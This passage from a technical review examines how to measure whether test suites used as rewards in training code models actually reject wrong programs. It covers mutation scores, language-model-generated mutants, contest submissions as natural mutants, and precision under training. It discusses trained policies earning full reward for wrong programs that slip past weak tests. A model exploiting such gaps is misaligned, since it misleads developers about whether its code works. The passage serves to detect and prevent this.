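Suite size seems to matter less when language models write the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the size-controlled analysis with 101,123 tests from 11 language models. The tests covered 318 methods from Defects4J that had contained real bugs, and the mutants came from a rule-based tool. In the pooled sample, the correlation between the number of tests and the raw mutation score was only 0.03. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between the number of test functions and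 the score. One possible reason is that models write more tests for classes that are harder to test.

Zhao and colleagues found that mutation scores were informative for comparing different models' tests, even at a fixed suite size, when the models had seen the correct code. This comparison has only 13 data points, one for each model setting, and each combines suites for many methods. It supports using the score to choose a model to write tests, but is weaker evidence for using it to compare two suites for a single task.

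When the models were given the buggy version, mutation testing didn't apply. It requires tests that pass on the original program, but tests that expose a bug in that program fail on it. An auditor whose reference solution is wrong has the same problem, because the procedure discards the tests that would reveal the error.

Language models can also write the mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) evaluates such mutants with three measures of coupling: whether the tests that reveal a real bug also kill them, the share of mutants coupled to real bugs, and their average Ochiai coefficient. Better values would make each surviving mutant a more promising target for a new test, but they wouldn't show that the mutation score ranks test suites correctly. If most of the mutants imitated the same bug, a single test could kill all of those and produce a high score.

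### Reading the score as a rate of missed faults

The best case for treating the score as a rate comes from an older study. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used a C program called Space, which the European Space Agency developed and which came with 38 real faults and 13,585 tests. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each. On average, a suite killed 75% of the mutants and caught 77% of the real faults. (They treated any mutant that survived all 13,585 tests as equivalent.)

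The averages agree closely, but individual suites varied much more in the share of faults they caught (53% to 97%) than in the share of mutants they killed (65% to 82%). Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and, as Just and colleagues report, found only a weak correlation between mutants killed and faults caught.

Andrews and colleagues also tested seven smaller C programs, whose faults experienced programmers had planted by hand. On average, the percentage of mutants killed was 22 points higher than the percentage of faults caught. For one program, Replace, the average suite killed 93% of the mutants but caught only 67% of the faults. This is probably because the people who built this collection had thrown out every fault that 350 or more of their tests detected, so the remaining faults were unusually hard to catch.

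Andrews and colleagues concluded that hand-planted faults are unrepresentative and that mutants are a better substitute for real ones. For a reward designer, though, the seven programs with hand-planted faults may be more relevant. Training favours programs that pass the tests, so over time it could remove the mistakes that are easy to catch and leave the hard ones. A mutation score that accurately indicated the rate of missed faults at the start of training could then be much too optimistic later.

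The rate also depends on which mistakes the policy makes most often. The policy in the earlier leap-year example wrote eight programs. Three used the every-fourth-year rule and two crashed. The suite {2024, 2023, 2000} kills five of the eight mutants but accepts three of the five wrong programs, a false positive rate of 60%. The suite {2024, 2023, 1900} kills only four mutants but accepts none of the wrong programs, so it is the better suite for this policy despite its lower score.

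To strengthen a suite, a reward designer needs only coupling between mutants and real faults. Each surviving mutant suggests a test, and the work is useful if some of those tests reject wrong programs that the policy would have written. Deciding which suites to repair first, or which tasks to drop, requires ranking suites by score. The evidence supports such ranking when scores differ widely, but these studies compared suites for the same program or averages over many programs, so they are little help in judging whether a task with a score of 0.9 has a better suite than a different task with 0.8. None of these studies offers a way to calculate from the score what fraction of wrong programs will earn reward. Estimating that fraction requires wrong programs from the policy, or from a model that makes similar mistakes.

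## Making mutants with fixed rules and with language models

An auditor who mutates a reference solution must decide which code to change, what kinds of changes to make, how many to put in each mutant, and whether to pick them with fixed rules or a language model. These choices can change the same tests' score by 30 percentage points.

### Where to plant the changes

If the task asks for one short function, the auditor can mutate all of it. In a repository task, the reference solution is a patch that may change ten lines out of a hundred thousand. Mutants in those lines show whether the tests check the new behaviour, while mutants elsewhere show whether the pass-to-pass tests would detect a policy breaking old code. Both are worth knowing, but a combined score would mostly reflect the old code because there is much more of it.

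Mutating only the changed lines can be too narrow, since a fix often depends on the functions around it. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models write tests, allows changes anywhere in the files that the reference patch modified. It also gives the model that writes the mutants a record of the code that the fail-to-pass tests execute. In a trial on 100 tasks, 69% of the mutants written with this guidance made a fail-to-pass test fail, compared with 15% of those written without it. Some of the mutants that passed these tests may have revealed gaps in them, but most of the unguided ones were probably unrelated to the issue.

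If a patch has several parts, another simple way to make a mutant is to undo one part and keep the rest. This imitates an incomplete fix, and it works even when the patch only deletes code and so has no new lines to mutate.

### Fixed rules and the tools that apply them

Toolmakers have written hundreds of mutation operators, but most belong to a few families. The table gives a Python example of each family, based on *Mutation Operators*, a catalogue that accompanies the Python mutation tool irradiate. The last column is a rough guide to what a surviving mutant means, assuming it isn't equivalent to the original program.

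| Family | Original | Mutant | If it survives, the tests probably lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `price + tax` | `price - tax` | a check of the computed amount |
| Comparison | `n >= 50` | `n > 50` | an input exactly at the limit |
| Logic | `a and b` | `a or b` | a case where only one condition holds |
| Condition | `if x is None:` | `if False:` | a case where `x` is `None` |
| Constant | `retries = 3` | `retries = 4` | a case that depends on the exact number |
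| Return value | `return total` | `return None` | any check of the result |
| Deletion | `cache.clear()` | `pass` | a check that the cache is empty afterwards |
| Loop | `for x in items:` | `for x in []:` | a check of what the loop does |
| Method call | `name.lower()` | `name.upper()` | an input where letter case matters |
| Exception | `except ValueError:` | `except Exception:` | a case that raises some other error |

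Python mutation tools include mutmut, cosmic-ray, mutpy and irradiate, and their rules differ considerably. Cosmic-ray tries every replacement among 12 binary operators, so a single `%` produces 11 mutants, while irradiate makes only one, by replacing `%` with `/`. Mutpy has extra rules for classes, such as removing a call to the parent class's version of a method. Irradiate skips every function that has a decorator, so it makes no mutants if the reference solution is a single decorated function. A decorator is a line above a Python function that changes how it behaves, for example by caching its results.

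The best-known Java tools are PIT, which changes the compiled program, and Major, which works on the source code during compilation. By default, PIT uses only operators whose mutants are not too easy to detect and are rarely equivalent. For instance, it leaves out the operator that replaces a newly created object with `null`, because its mutants tend to crash even under weak tests.

Fixed rules are fast, cost almost nothing to run and produce the same mutants every time, but they don't account for what the code means. A rule can swap `lower` for `upper` if someone has listed that pair, but it can't swap two similar functions that exist only in the repository being tested.

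### One change or several

All of these tools normally plant one change at a time. A mutant with more than one change is called a higher-order mutant. Single changes are a sensible default because tests that kill all single-change mutants also kill nearly all combinations, as Offutt found in experiments. Running every combination would also be impractical, since 1,000 single-change mutants can form almost 500,000 pairs.

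A combined mutant is worth adding when its changes partly hide each other, as those of mutants H and J do in the leap-year example. Any year that kills the combined mutant also kills H and J separately, so it is harder to kill than either.

Such combinations are hard to find without running them all, but a language model may be able to suggest some. In a small experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, asked GPT-4o to put several changes into each mutant. The share of mutants coupled to a real bug rose from 38% to 51%, but the share that compiled fell from 82% to 70%. The share of bugs with at least one coupled mutant stayed at 93%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to ask for several changes per mutant if an auditor mainly wants each likely mistake represented at least once.

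### Letting a language model choose the change

Language models can make mutants by filling in a blank. *μBERT* (Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2022) uses CodeBERT, a small model trained on 6.4 million programs to predict hidden tokens. The tool hides one token of a Java program, takes CodeBERT's five most likely predictions, and makes a mutant from each. It then discards the mutants that don't compile or that match the original code. The remaining mutants are usually code a programmer might have written, because CodeBERT was trained on real code.

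Their own example happens to be a leap-year function, which returns true if

`year%4==0 && (year%100!=0 || year%400==0)`

With the first `%` hidden, the predictions give two mutants, `year / 4` and `year - 4`. With the `4` hidden, CodeBERT predicts 4, 100, 400, 10 and 2, which gives four more mutants. The four leap-year tests from earlier kill them as follows.

| Mutant of `year % 4` | 2024 | 2023 | 1900 | 2000 |
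|---|---|---|---|---|
| `year / 4` | kills | | | kills |
| `year - 4` | kills | | | kills |
| `year % 100` | kills | | | |
| `year % 400` | kills | | | |
| `year % 10` | kills | | | |
| `year % 2` | | | | |

The last mutant treats every even year as a leap year, except for the usual centuries, and it survives all four tests. A test with 2022 would kill it. The suite seemed to have at most two gaps, from mutants E and G, but this mutant reveals another. A policy that wrote this program would earn full reward. PIT's optional rules for constants could not make this mutant, because they replace a number $c$ with 1, 0, −1, $-c$, $c+1$ or $c-1$, and none of these turns 4 into 2.

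On 40 real faults from Defects4J, tests that killed all of μBERT's 9,077 mutants caught 27 faults, and tests that killed all of PIT's 39,022 mutants caught 26. μBERT did about as well with less than a quarter of the mutants. *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) describes a later version that hides more kinds of token and can make up to 25 mutants from the line `res = a + b`.

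*LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) uses a larger model to rewrite whole fragments of JavaScript. The tool takes a condition, part of a loop header, or the object or arguments of a function call, and replaces it with the word PLACEHOLDER. The prompt gives the model the original fragment and up to 200 lines of surrounding code, and instructs it to write three buggy replacements, each with a short explanation of how the program's behaviour would change. The tool discards invalid and duplicate replacements and passes the rest to StrykerJS, a rule-based tool, which runs the tests. In a library that compresses folders, one mutant requests write access to a folder where the original code requests read access. This resembles a bug that a user of the library had reported, and no StrykerJS rule produces it.

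LLMorpheus is more wasteful than fixed rules. In 13 JavaScript packages, 29% of the 9,967 replacements it suggested were not valid code. Tip and colleagues checked a sample of its surviving mutants by hand and judged 20% to be equivalent, compared with 1% for StrykerJS, which uses fixed rules.

A language model's mutants also change from run to run. For one package, 97% of the distinct mutants appeared in all five runs at the model's least random setting, but only 0.4% did at a much more random one. An auditor who wants to compare a suite before and after a repair should save the mutants, since rerunning the prompt may not reproduce them.

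### How the approaches compare on real bugs

In the largest comparison, Wang and colleagues took 851 Java bugs, mutated the fixed version of each program near the bug, and checked which tests killed the mutants. They counted a mutant as coupled if at least one test that reveals the real bug also kills the mutant. They tried existing tools and their own prompt, LLMut, which gives the model six real bugs as examples and asks for one mutant per line of code. The last three rows of the table use the same model, DeepSeek-V3. The BugFarm tool first predicts which lines to change, then has the model rewrite the whole method.

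| Method | Bugs with a coupled mutant | Mutants coupled | Mutants killed | Compile | Duplicates | Seconds per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT, all operators | 40.1% | 23.5% | 54.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 52.1% | 97% | 0% | 0.08 |
| μBERT | 60.5% | 47.3% | 67.7% | 26.5% | 1.7% | 2.34 |
| BugFarm | 58.9% | 48.0% | 78.7% | 77.5% | 4.5% | 7.29 |
| LLMorpheus | 69.3% | 52.0% | 75.9% | 68.1% | 6.9% | 5.44 |
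| LLMut | 91.1% | 50.8% | 74.9% | 77.6% | 7.5% | 2.57 |

LLMut represented far more of the bugs than any rule-based tool. When Wang and colleagues cut every method to the same number of mutants, LLMut still represented 89% of the bugs, against 69% for Major. But using a language model doesn't guarantee a good result. BugFarm did worse than Major on this measure. LLMut with StarChat, a small older model, covered only 38.5% of the bugs, and five out of six of its mutants failed to compile.

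Many of the bugs are old and public, so the models may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues therefore included 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o with the LLMut prompt produced a coupled mutant for 208 of these (85%), and Major for 138 (56%). The result is encouraging for auditors, because contest problems resemble many of the short tasks in reward training. The figures are still too optimistic for an audit, since all the methods made their mutants within a few lines of a known bug, and an auditor doesn't know where the policy will go wrong.

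About 11% of LLMut's mutants failed exactly the same tests as the real bug, compared with 10% of Major's. Nearly all of LLMut's advantage in coupling came from mutants that failed some of the bug-revealing tests and other tests as well. These mutants are broader faults, which may be why the developers' tests killed 75% of LLMut's mutants but only 52% of Major's.

Language models need only modest amounts of text and time to write mutants. LLMut used about 126 input tokens and 58 output tokens per mutant, while BugFarm needed 366 output tokens because it repeats the entire method. Two or three seconds per mutant is slower than PIT, but many repositories take longer than that to run their tests once.

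### Hard mutants for repository tasks

SWE-Mutation uses an agent to write the mutants, meaning a language model that can explore the repository and run commands. Sun and colleagues built 2,636 mutants, 1,664 from 500 Python tasks and 972 from 300 tasks in nine other languages. They wanted to measure how well models write test suites, using mutants that weak suites miss.

The pipeline has four stages. The first, Locate, picks the files and traces the code that the fail-to-pass tests execute. In the Mutation stage, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the official tests, inserts a bug of a specified type and explains its reasoning. Sun and colleagues based their five groups of bugs on mistakes that models commonly make in such tasks.

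| Group | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to the caller | a missing key raises an error | a missing key returns `None` |
| Boundaries and conditions | `len(batch) >= 50` | `len(batch) > 50` |
| Types and data | exact decimal arithmetic | ordinary floating-point arithmetic |
| State and order of calls | each call starts with an empty list | all calls share one list |
| Test expectations | the error text is "Resource not found" | the error text is "The requested item does not exist" |

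Some of these are ordinary operators, such as the change from `>=` to `>`, applied at a place the model chooses. The Judge stage sends a mutant back for revision unless it stays within the permitted files, compiles and fails at least one fail-to-pass test. Finally, in the Self-Play stage, the model writes ten test suites for the task. The pipeline ranks the mutants by how many of these suites they evade and keeps those in the top half that evade more than three.

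The Judge stage requires the official tests to kill every mutant in the benchmark. The mutants can therefore measure a model's tests against the official ones, but they can't reveal gaps in the official tests. An auditor of a reward suite could reuse the pipeline only by dropping that requirement and finding another way to confirm that each mutant is wrong.

Sun and colleagues use two main metrics. The verified reproduction rate is the share of tasks for which a model's suite fails on the original buggy code and passes on the reference solution. The relative detection rate concerns the mutants. For task $i$, let $M_i$ be the set of mutants, $B_i$ those that the repository's existing tests kill and $G_i$ those that the model's suite kills. Then

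$$\text{RDR} = \frac{\sum_i |G_i \setminus B_i|}{\sum_i |M_i \setminus B_i|},$$

where $G_i \setminus B_i$ means the mutants in $G_i$ that are not in $B_i$. When a model repairs an existing suite, it gets credit only for new kills. When it writes a suite from scratch, $B_i$ is empty and the rate is simply the raw mutation score over all tasks.

Writing test suites from scratch with a basic agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a verified reproduction rate of only 10.2% but a detection rate of 36.2%. This gap suggests a problem with the detection rate. Tasks have at most five mutants each, so the suites that passed verification can account for at most about 15 of the 36 points. The rest came from suites that either missed the original bug or rejected the reference solution. A suite that rejects the reference will probably reject the mutants too, and the formula counts those rejections as detections.

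To see how much the choice of mutants matters, Sun and colleagues also tested the suites on two simpler sets of mutants. For the first, they applied cosmic-ray's operators at random to the files in the patch. For the second, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write mutants from examples of the five groups, without the rest of the pipeline. The table shows detection rates for suites written from scratch.

| Model that wrote the tests | Cosmic-ray mutants | Mutants from a prompt | SWE-Mutation's mutants |
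|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 69.5% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 42.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 73.9% | 59.6% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.3% | 55.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.9% | 52.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.2% | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 55.6% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| Average | 71.04% | 55.0% | 39.81% |

The average fell from 71.04% to 39.81%, and about half of the drop came from replacing the operators with a simple prompt. The seven models rank in the same order on all three sets, but the top six are within about three points of each other with conventional mutants and spread over 30 points with SWE-Mutation's. Which model wrote the mutants mattered much less. In a separate test of suite repair, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-Coder changed detection rates by less than 1.5 points. All the tested models date from 2025, and current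 ones would probably detect more.

### Reading a score together with its mutants

In the LLMorpheus study, the developers' tests for the package `node-jsonfile` score 92% on StrykerJS's mutants and 69% on LLMorpheus's. For `node-geo-point`, the scores are 62% and 74%, so neither tool is consistently stricter. In the leap-year example, the single test 2024 kills one of the eight original mutants but five of μBERT's six. In experiments with STING, a tool for strengthening the tests of repository tasks, mutants made by operators survived in 10% of tasks and those made by language models survived in 76%. To interpret a mutation score, a reader therefore needs to know which code the mutants changed, what produced them and which ones were discarded.

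Some mutants crash as soon as they run, which raises the score even if the tests check almost nothing. Model-written mutants in Python are especially prone to this. When Wang and colleagues examined Java mutants that failed to compile, 61% used a method, variable or type that didn't exist or passed the wrong arguments. Java's compiler rejects such code, but Python accepts it and fails only when the line runs. Suppose a model writes 100 mutants, of which 76 are sound, 14 have errors of this kind, and 10 aren't valid code and are discarded. A suite that kills half of the sound mutants should score 0.50, but the 14 crashes raise its score to 52/90, or 0.58. One remedy is to run each mutant on an ordinary input without checking the result, and to exclude those that crash.

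Other mutants change something the task never specified. Tip and colleagues found surviving mutants that only sent a message to a different log or reworded an error, and they couldn't decide whether these were faults. Trying to kill such mutants harms a reward suite, because only an over-strict test can do it. SWE-Mutation's "test expectations" group has this problem. If the issue doesn't prescribe the text "Resource not found", a program with a different message is correct, but a model's suite loses credit for accepting it.

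Selecting mutants because they survive lowers the score in a similarly artificial way. Suppose that every suite kills 60 of 100 mutants and that half of the suites kill each of the other 40. The average score is 0.80. Removing the 60 easy mutants lowers it to 0.50, although no suite has changed. SWE-Mutation's Self-Play stage selects mutants this way, and Sun and colleagues describe no equivalent step for the two simpler sets. The filter therefore accounts for part of the fall from 71% to 40%, but the published figures don't show how much. Hard mutants are still the most useful for deciding which tests to write next, but an auditor should calculate the score before selecting them.

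## Using wrong submissions and model samples as mutants

An auditor can run the suite on wrong programs that people or models wrote while trying to solve the task, instead of planting faults. These natural mutants contain real mistakes, so there is no need to show that the faults are realistic. They include wrong algorithms and misread requirements, which small changes to a reference solution rarely reproduce. If the auditor also runs correct programs, the same experiment shows how often the suite rejects them, which a mutation score does not measure. The hard part is finding the programs and establishing which are wrong.

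Most of the evidence comes from programming contests. Sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder have judged millions of submissions but mostly keep their tests private. People who build training sets from these problems therefore write new tests, which they can check against old submissions that already have a verdict.

### True positive and true negative rates

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, did this for CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems from DeepMind. They treated each suite as a classifier and measured two rates:

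$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct programs that pass}}{\text{all correct programs}}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that fail}}{\text{all wrong programs}}.$$

TPR stands for true positive rate and TNR for true negative rate, where "positive" means the suite accepts the program. In the leap-year example, the policy wrote three correct programs and five wrong ones. The suite {2024, 2023} accepts all three correct programs and rejects only the two wrong ones that crash, so its TPR is 3/3 and its TNR is 2/5. Adding 1900 raises the TNR to 5/5.

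The TNR is the fraction of wrong programs in the pool that the suite kills, so it is a mutation score over natural mutants. If the labels are right, there are no equivalent mutants to exclude, because every wrong program fails on some valid input. If the pool is also representative of the programs the policy writes, 1 − TNR estimates the false positive rate $\rho^+$, and 1 − TPR estimates the false negative rate $\rho^-$.

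A high TNR means little without a high TPR, because a suite that rejects everything has a TNR of 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues found many suites close to this extreme, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each of 10,166 problems (1.72 million in all). On more than 4,000 problems, the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones. About a third of the original tests had inputs that broke the problem's rules. Other tests accepted only one answer to problems with several correct answers.

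Planted faults would probably not have revealed the second defect, since an over-strict test can still kill many mutants. Running a pool of correct programs reveals it immediately, because the test rejects some of them. With the largest version of the new tests, both rates were high for almost twice as many problems.

### The share of accepted programs that are correct

Training reinforces the programs that pass, so a reward designer also needs to know how many of those are correct. This share is called precision. If a fraction $q$ of all candidate programs is correct, then

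$$\text{precision} = \frac{q \cdot \text{TPR}}{q \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-q)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

*CP-Agent* (2026) describes a system for solving contest problems and reports how its generated tests performed on 117 candidate programs. The contest site's judge found 66 of the programs correct and 51 wrong. The generated tests accepted 47 of the correct programs and 11 of the wrong ones, so the TPR was 71%, the TNR 78% and the precision 47/58, or 81%. The table applies this TPR and TNR to 1,000 candidates with different values of $q$.

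| Share of candidates that are correct | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 641 | 22 | 97% |
| 56% (the real case) | 402 | 94 | 81% |
| 10% | 71 | 194 | 27% |

Tests with the same true positive and true negative rates reward almost only correct programs on a task that the policy usually solves, but mostly wrong ones on a task that it rarely solves. Neither the true negative rate nor a mutation score reflects this difference, because both ignore how often the policy succeeds. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the tasks that the policy rarely solves.

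In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the precision of three sets of tests: their own HardTests, the original CodeContests tests, and the tests of TACO, another collection of contest problems. They used programs written by models and by people. Three models each wrote 10 programs for each of 1,253 problems, and the human programs were 10 submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They used official tests or the site's judge to determine which programs were correct.

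| Who wrote the programs | Precision of TACO's tests | Precision of CodeContests' tests | Precision of HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 61.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| People | 81.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

The three models worked on the same problems, so the rise from the 7B model to GPT-4o comes from the programs, not the tests. Much of it probably follows from the formula above, since a stronger model writes correct programs more often. For the hardest problems, only 18% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct.

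The choice of pool can also change which suite looks best. HardTests has the highest precision for all three models, but TACO's tests do slightly better on human submissions. An auditor who used only human submissions would therefore have picked the worse suite for training these models. He et al. attribute HardTests' advantage on model programs to how often those programs are too slow. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30.0% of the models' failures but only 14.9% of people's, and HardTests includes larger inputs that catch slow programs.

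### Tests written against the pool that scores them

Several teams use natural mutants both to improve their tests and to grade them. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 revise its tests up to three times, using reports on wrong submissions that passed and correct ones that failed. The pool averaged 309 correct and 594 wrong submissions per problem. Over the three revisions, the share of correct submissions that passed (TPR) rose from 86.0% to 89.4%, and the share of wrong submissions that failed (TNR) rose from 89.4% to 90.9%.

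In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected about 6,000 submissions that contest judges had rejected but the CodeContests+ tests accepted, and had language models write a test to break each one. The true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong submissions that the tests reject, rose from 85.7% to 96.3% on 1,000 problems with a single right answer, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on another 1,000 with several acceptable answers.

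The new tests therefore closed about three quarters of the gaps that this pool had already revealed. They may have closed far fewer of the gaps that it hadn't revealed. The perfect result of *AetherCode* is the extreme case, because its experts had written tests against the same wrong solutions. Some of its 456 problems have only about 20 of these. Even if the experts had never seen them, rejecting all of a random sample of $n$ wrong programs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate as high as

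$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 14% for $n = 20$ and 3% for $n = 100$.

A simple remedy is to hold out part of the pool, write tests against the rest, and calculate the TNR only on the held-out part. Near-copies of the same mistake should all go in the same part. Tests written to kill planted faults can overfit in the same way, but this is easier to remedy because the auditor can use another tool to generate new mutants on demand.

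Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, even for the same tests. The table shows what Cai et al. and Shi et al. found for three older suites.

| Suite | TPR and TNR in CodeContests-O | TPR and TNR in CodeHacker, single-answer problems |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2%, 81.5% | 99.0%, 76.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 83.8%, 89.4% | 96.0%, 85.7% |
| HardTests | 68.1%, 89.2% | 98.3%, 79.3% |

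HardTests has by far the lowest TPR in one study and nearly the highest in the other. The most likely reason is that Shi and colleagues removed tests with invalid inputs before measuring, and excluded problems with several right answers from this part of their study. They also used only C++ programs. An auditor comparing two suites should run both on the same pool of programs, with the same rules for valid inputs and acceptable answers.

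### Deciding which programs are wrong

Every rate depends on the labels, which usually come from other tests. The evaluation can become circular if those include the tests being evaluated, as in *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper sampled programs from three DeepSeek models and labelled a program correct if it passed the public tests, CodeContests' generated tests and the paper's own new tests. A wrong program that passes all three suites is therefore labelled correct and can't lower any suite's TNR. Every program labelled correct also passes the new tests, so their TPR should be 100%. The paper reports 91.4% (with a TNR of 87.8%), so the calculation must have differed from the description.

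CodeContests' generated tests are also a poor basis for labels. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 257 problems from a cleaned version of CodeContests and found that on 81 of them, the original tests accepted more than 5% of the wrong solutions. They warn that when a solution labelled correct fails a new test, the cause may be a bad test, a bad label or an unsuitable problem.

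Verdicts from the contest site are better because problem setters write its tests to catch likely mistakes, but they aren't perfect either. Shi and colleagues argue that when their tests reject a "correct" submission, it usually has a bug that the site missed. Expert programmers checked 600 of the new tests and found them all valid, which supports this claim. But the new tests lowered the TPR by only about 0.2 percentage points. The older tests already rejected almost 4% of the submissions labelled correct, and hidden bugs may explain only a few of those rejections.

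Invalid tests can distort the TNR too. When Shi and colleagues removed them from CodeContests+, the TNR on problems with several acceptable answers fell from 82.2% to 82.1%. Some wrong programs had failed only because they received input that the problem ruled out, so these kills had raised the score without showing that the suite could detect a real mistake.

A mutant that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every test may be correct, so it needs a stronger check. This is true of both planted faults and natural mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) has language models write mutants that pass a problem's basic tests, then uses the larger EvalPlus suite to decide which are really wrong.

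### Easy failures and the mistakes that matter

Many wrong programs crash or fail on the example printed in the problem statement, so any suite rejects them. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wrong programs in a pool are of this kind. A suite that contains only the printed example has a TNR of 80%, and one that also catches half of the 20 programs with subtler mistakes has a TNR of 90%. The two rates differ by only ten points, even though the first suite catches none of the mistakes that are hard to find.

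Some studies therefore filter the pool. Cai and colleagues discarded submissions that didn't compile or couldn't run on the public tests. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called RobustTests in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. They had a language model write faulty programs and kept only those that passed some of the existing tests and failed others. When several failed exactly the same tests, they kept one.

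This filter removes easy failures and needs no outside judge, because failing a valid test is enough to show that a program is wrong. But it also removes the most important programs, the wrong ones that pass every test. With the leap-year suite {2024, 2023}, it keeps a program that always returns true, which fails on 2023, and discards the every-fourth-year rule, which passes both tests and would earn full reward. Tests aimed at the remaining programs may also catch the rule, but the pool can't be used to check whether they do.

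Zhang, Yan and colleagues use a diversity score for the tests and report neither a TPR nor a TNR. They inspected tests by hand and found that about 10% of those that had passed their checks were invalid.

CodeHacker does the reverse and keeps only wrong programs that the suite accepts. This is better for writing new tests, but it requires an independent verdict on each program. Neither selection is suitable for estimating a false positive rate. For example, the suite's TNR on CodeHacker's 6,000 submissions is zero by construction. The pool for that estimate should keep the easy failures in the proportions in which the policy produces them.

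Planted faults also include easy failures, such as mutants that crash immediately. Their number depends on the mutation operators, whereas the number of easy failures in a pool of wrong submissions or model samples depends on who or what wrote the programs.

### Old submissions and new policies

A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its wrong programs are harder to catch. Fu and colleagues' results show this. The table gives the TNR of three suites on programs by three models, from weakest to strongest.

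| Who wrote the programs | Public tests | CodeContests' generated tests | Klear-CodeTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 64.9% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.9% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.7% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The public tests rejected about two thirds of the weakest model's wrong programs and under a third of the strongest model's. The circular labels make the exact values doubtful, but they probably don't explain the trend, since all three models' programs were labelled the same way. A pool of old submissions, or of samples from an older model, is therefore likely to make a suite look better than it is at rejecting a current policy's wrong programs.

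Samples from the policy itself avoid this problem at first, but they soon go out of date as training continues. Suppose the policy's first 100 wrong programs include 90 that the suite rejects and 10 that it accepts, for a TNR of 90%. Training discourages the 90 and reinforces the 10. If a later batch of the same size contains 15 wrong programs that the suite rejects and 10 that it accepts, the TNR falls to 15/25, or 60%. The TNR on the saved pool is still 90%, because neither the suite nor the pool has changed.

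The auditor should therefore take new samples at intervals during training and first check the programs that pass, because only they can be false positives. The share of passing programs that turn out to be correct is a direct estimate of precision and requires no labels for rejected programs. To estimate the TPR and TNR, the auditor must also label some rejected programs. It makes sense to keep the old natural mutants, since a later change to the suite could reopen a gap that an earlier repair had closed.

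Labelling new samples is slow, even for contest problems. He and colleagues submitted their models' programs to Codeforces for verdicts, but found this far too slow to provide the reward during training. *AetherCode* adds that Codeforces limits how often people can submit and forbids automated crawlers on its judging pages. Planted faults depend only on the reference solution, so they stay the same throughout training and need no new labels. For the same reason, they never reflect what the policy has learned to do.

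### Results from training on the improved tests

Six of these projects trained a model on their tests and compared it with one trained on older tests. All six evaluated the models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The figures are the percentage of problems that each model solved in a single attempt. They are comparable only within a row, because the projects used different selections of problems and different training methods.

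| New tests | Model | Before training | Trained on older tests | Trained on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ (medium problems only) | Qwen2.5-32B | not reported | 78.6 (CodeContests) | 81.2 |
| HardTests | Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 37.0 (TACO) | 39.4 |
| Klear-CodeTest | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 57.3 (TACO) | 59.1 |
| CodeHacker | Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 43.9 (CodeContests+) | 46.7 |
| CodeContests-O | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1 | 29.6 (CodeContests+) | 34.6 |
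| RobustTests | Qwen3-32B | not reported | 65.4 (CodeContests+) | 67.8 |

CodeContests+ also gained 0.7 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. The RobustTests figure is for an all-or-nothing reward, and adding a small reward for partial success raised it to 68.4.

Every comparison favours the new tests, but most of the gains are small. Chambon and colleagues repeated some of their own training runs and found that a single run's score for a 7B model had a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either way. By that standard, a difference of less than 2 points between two single runs could easily be chance. The CodeHacker gain is only eight problems out of 287 (134 solved instead of 126), and the HardTests gain comes from a selection of only 105 problems. CodeContests-O's 5-point gain is harder to dismiss as chance.

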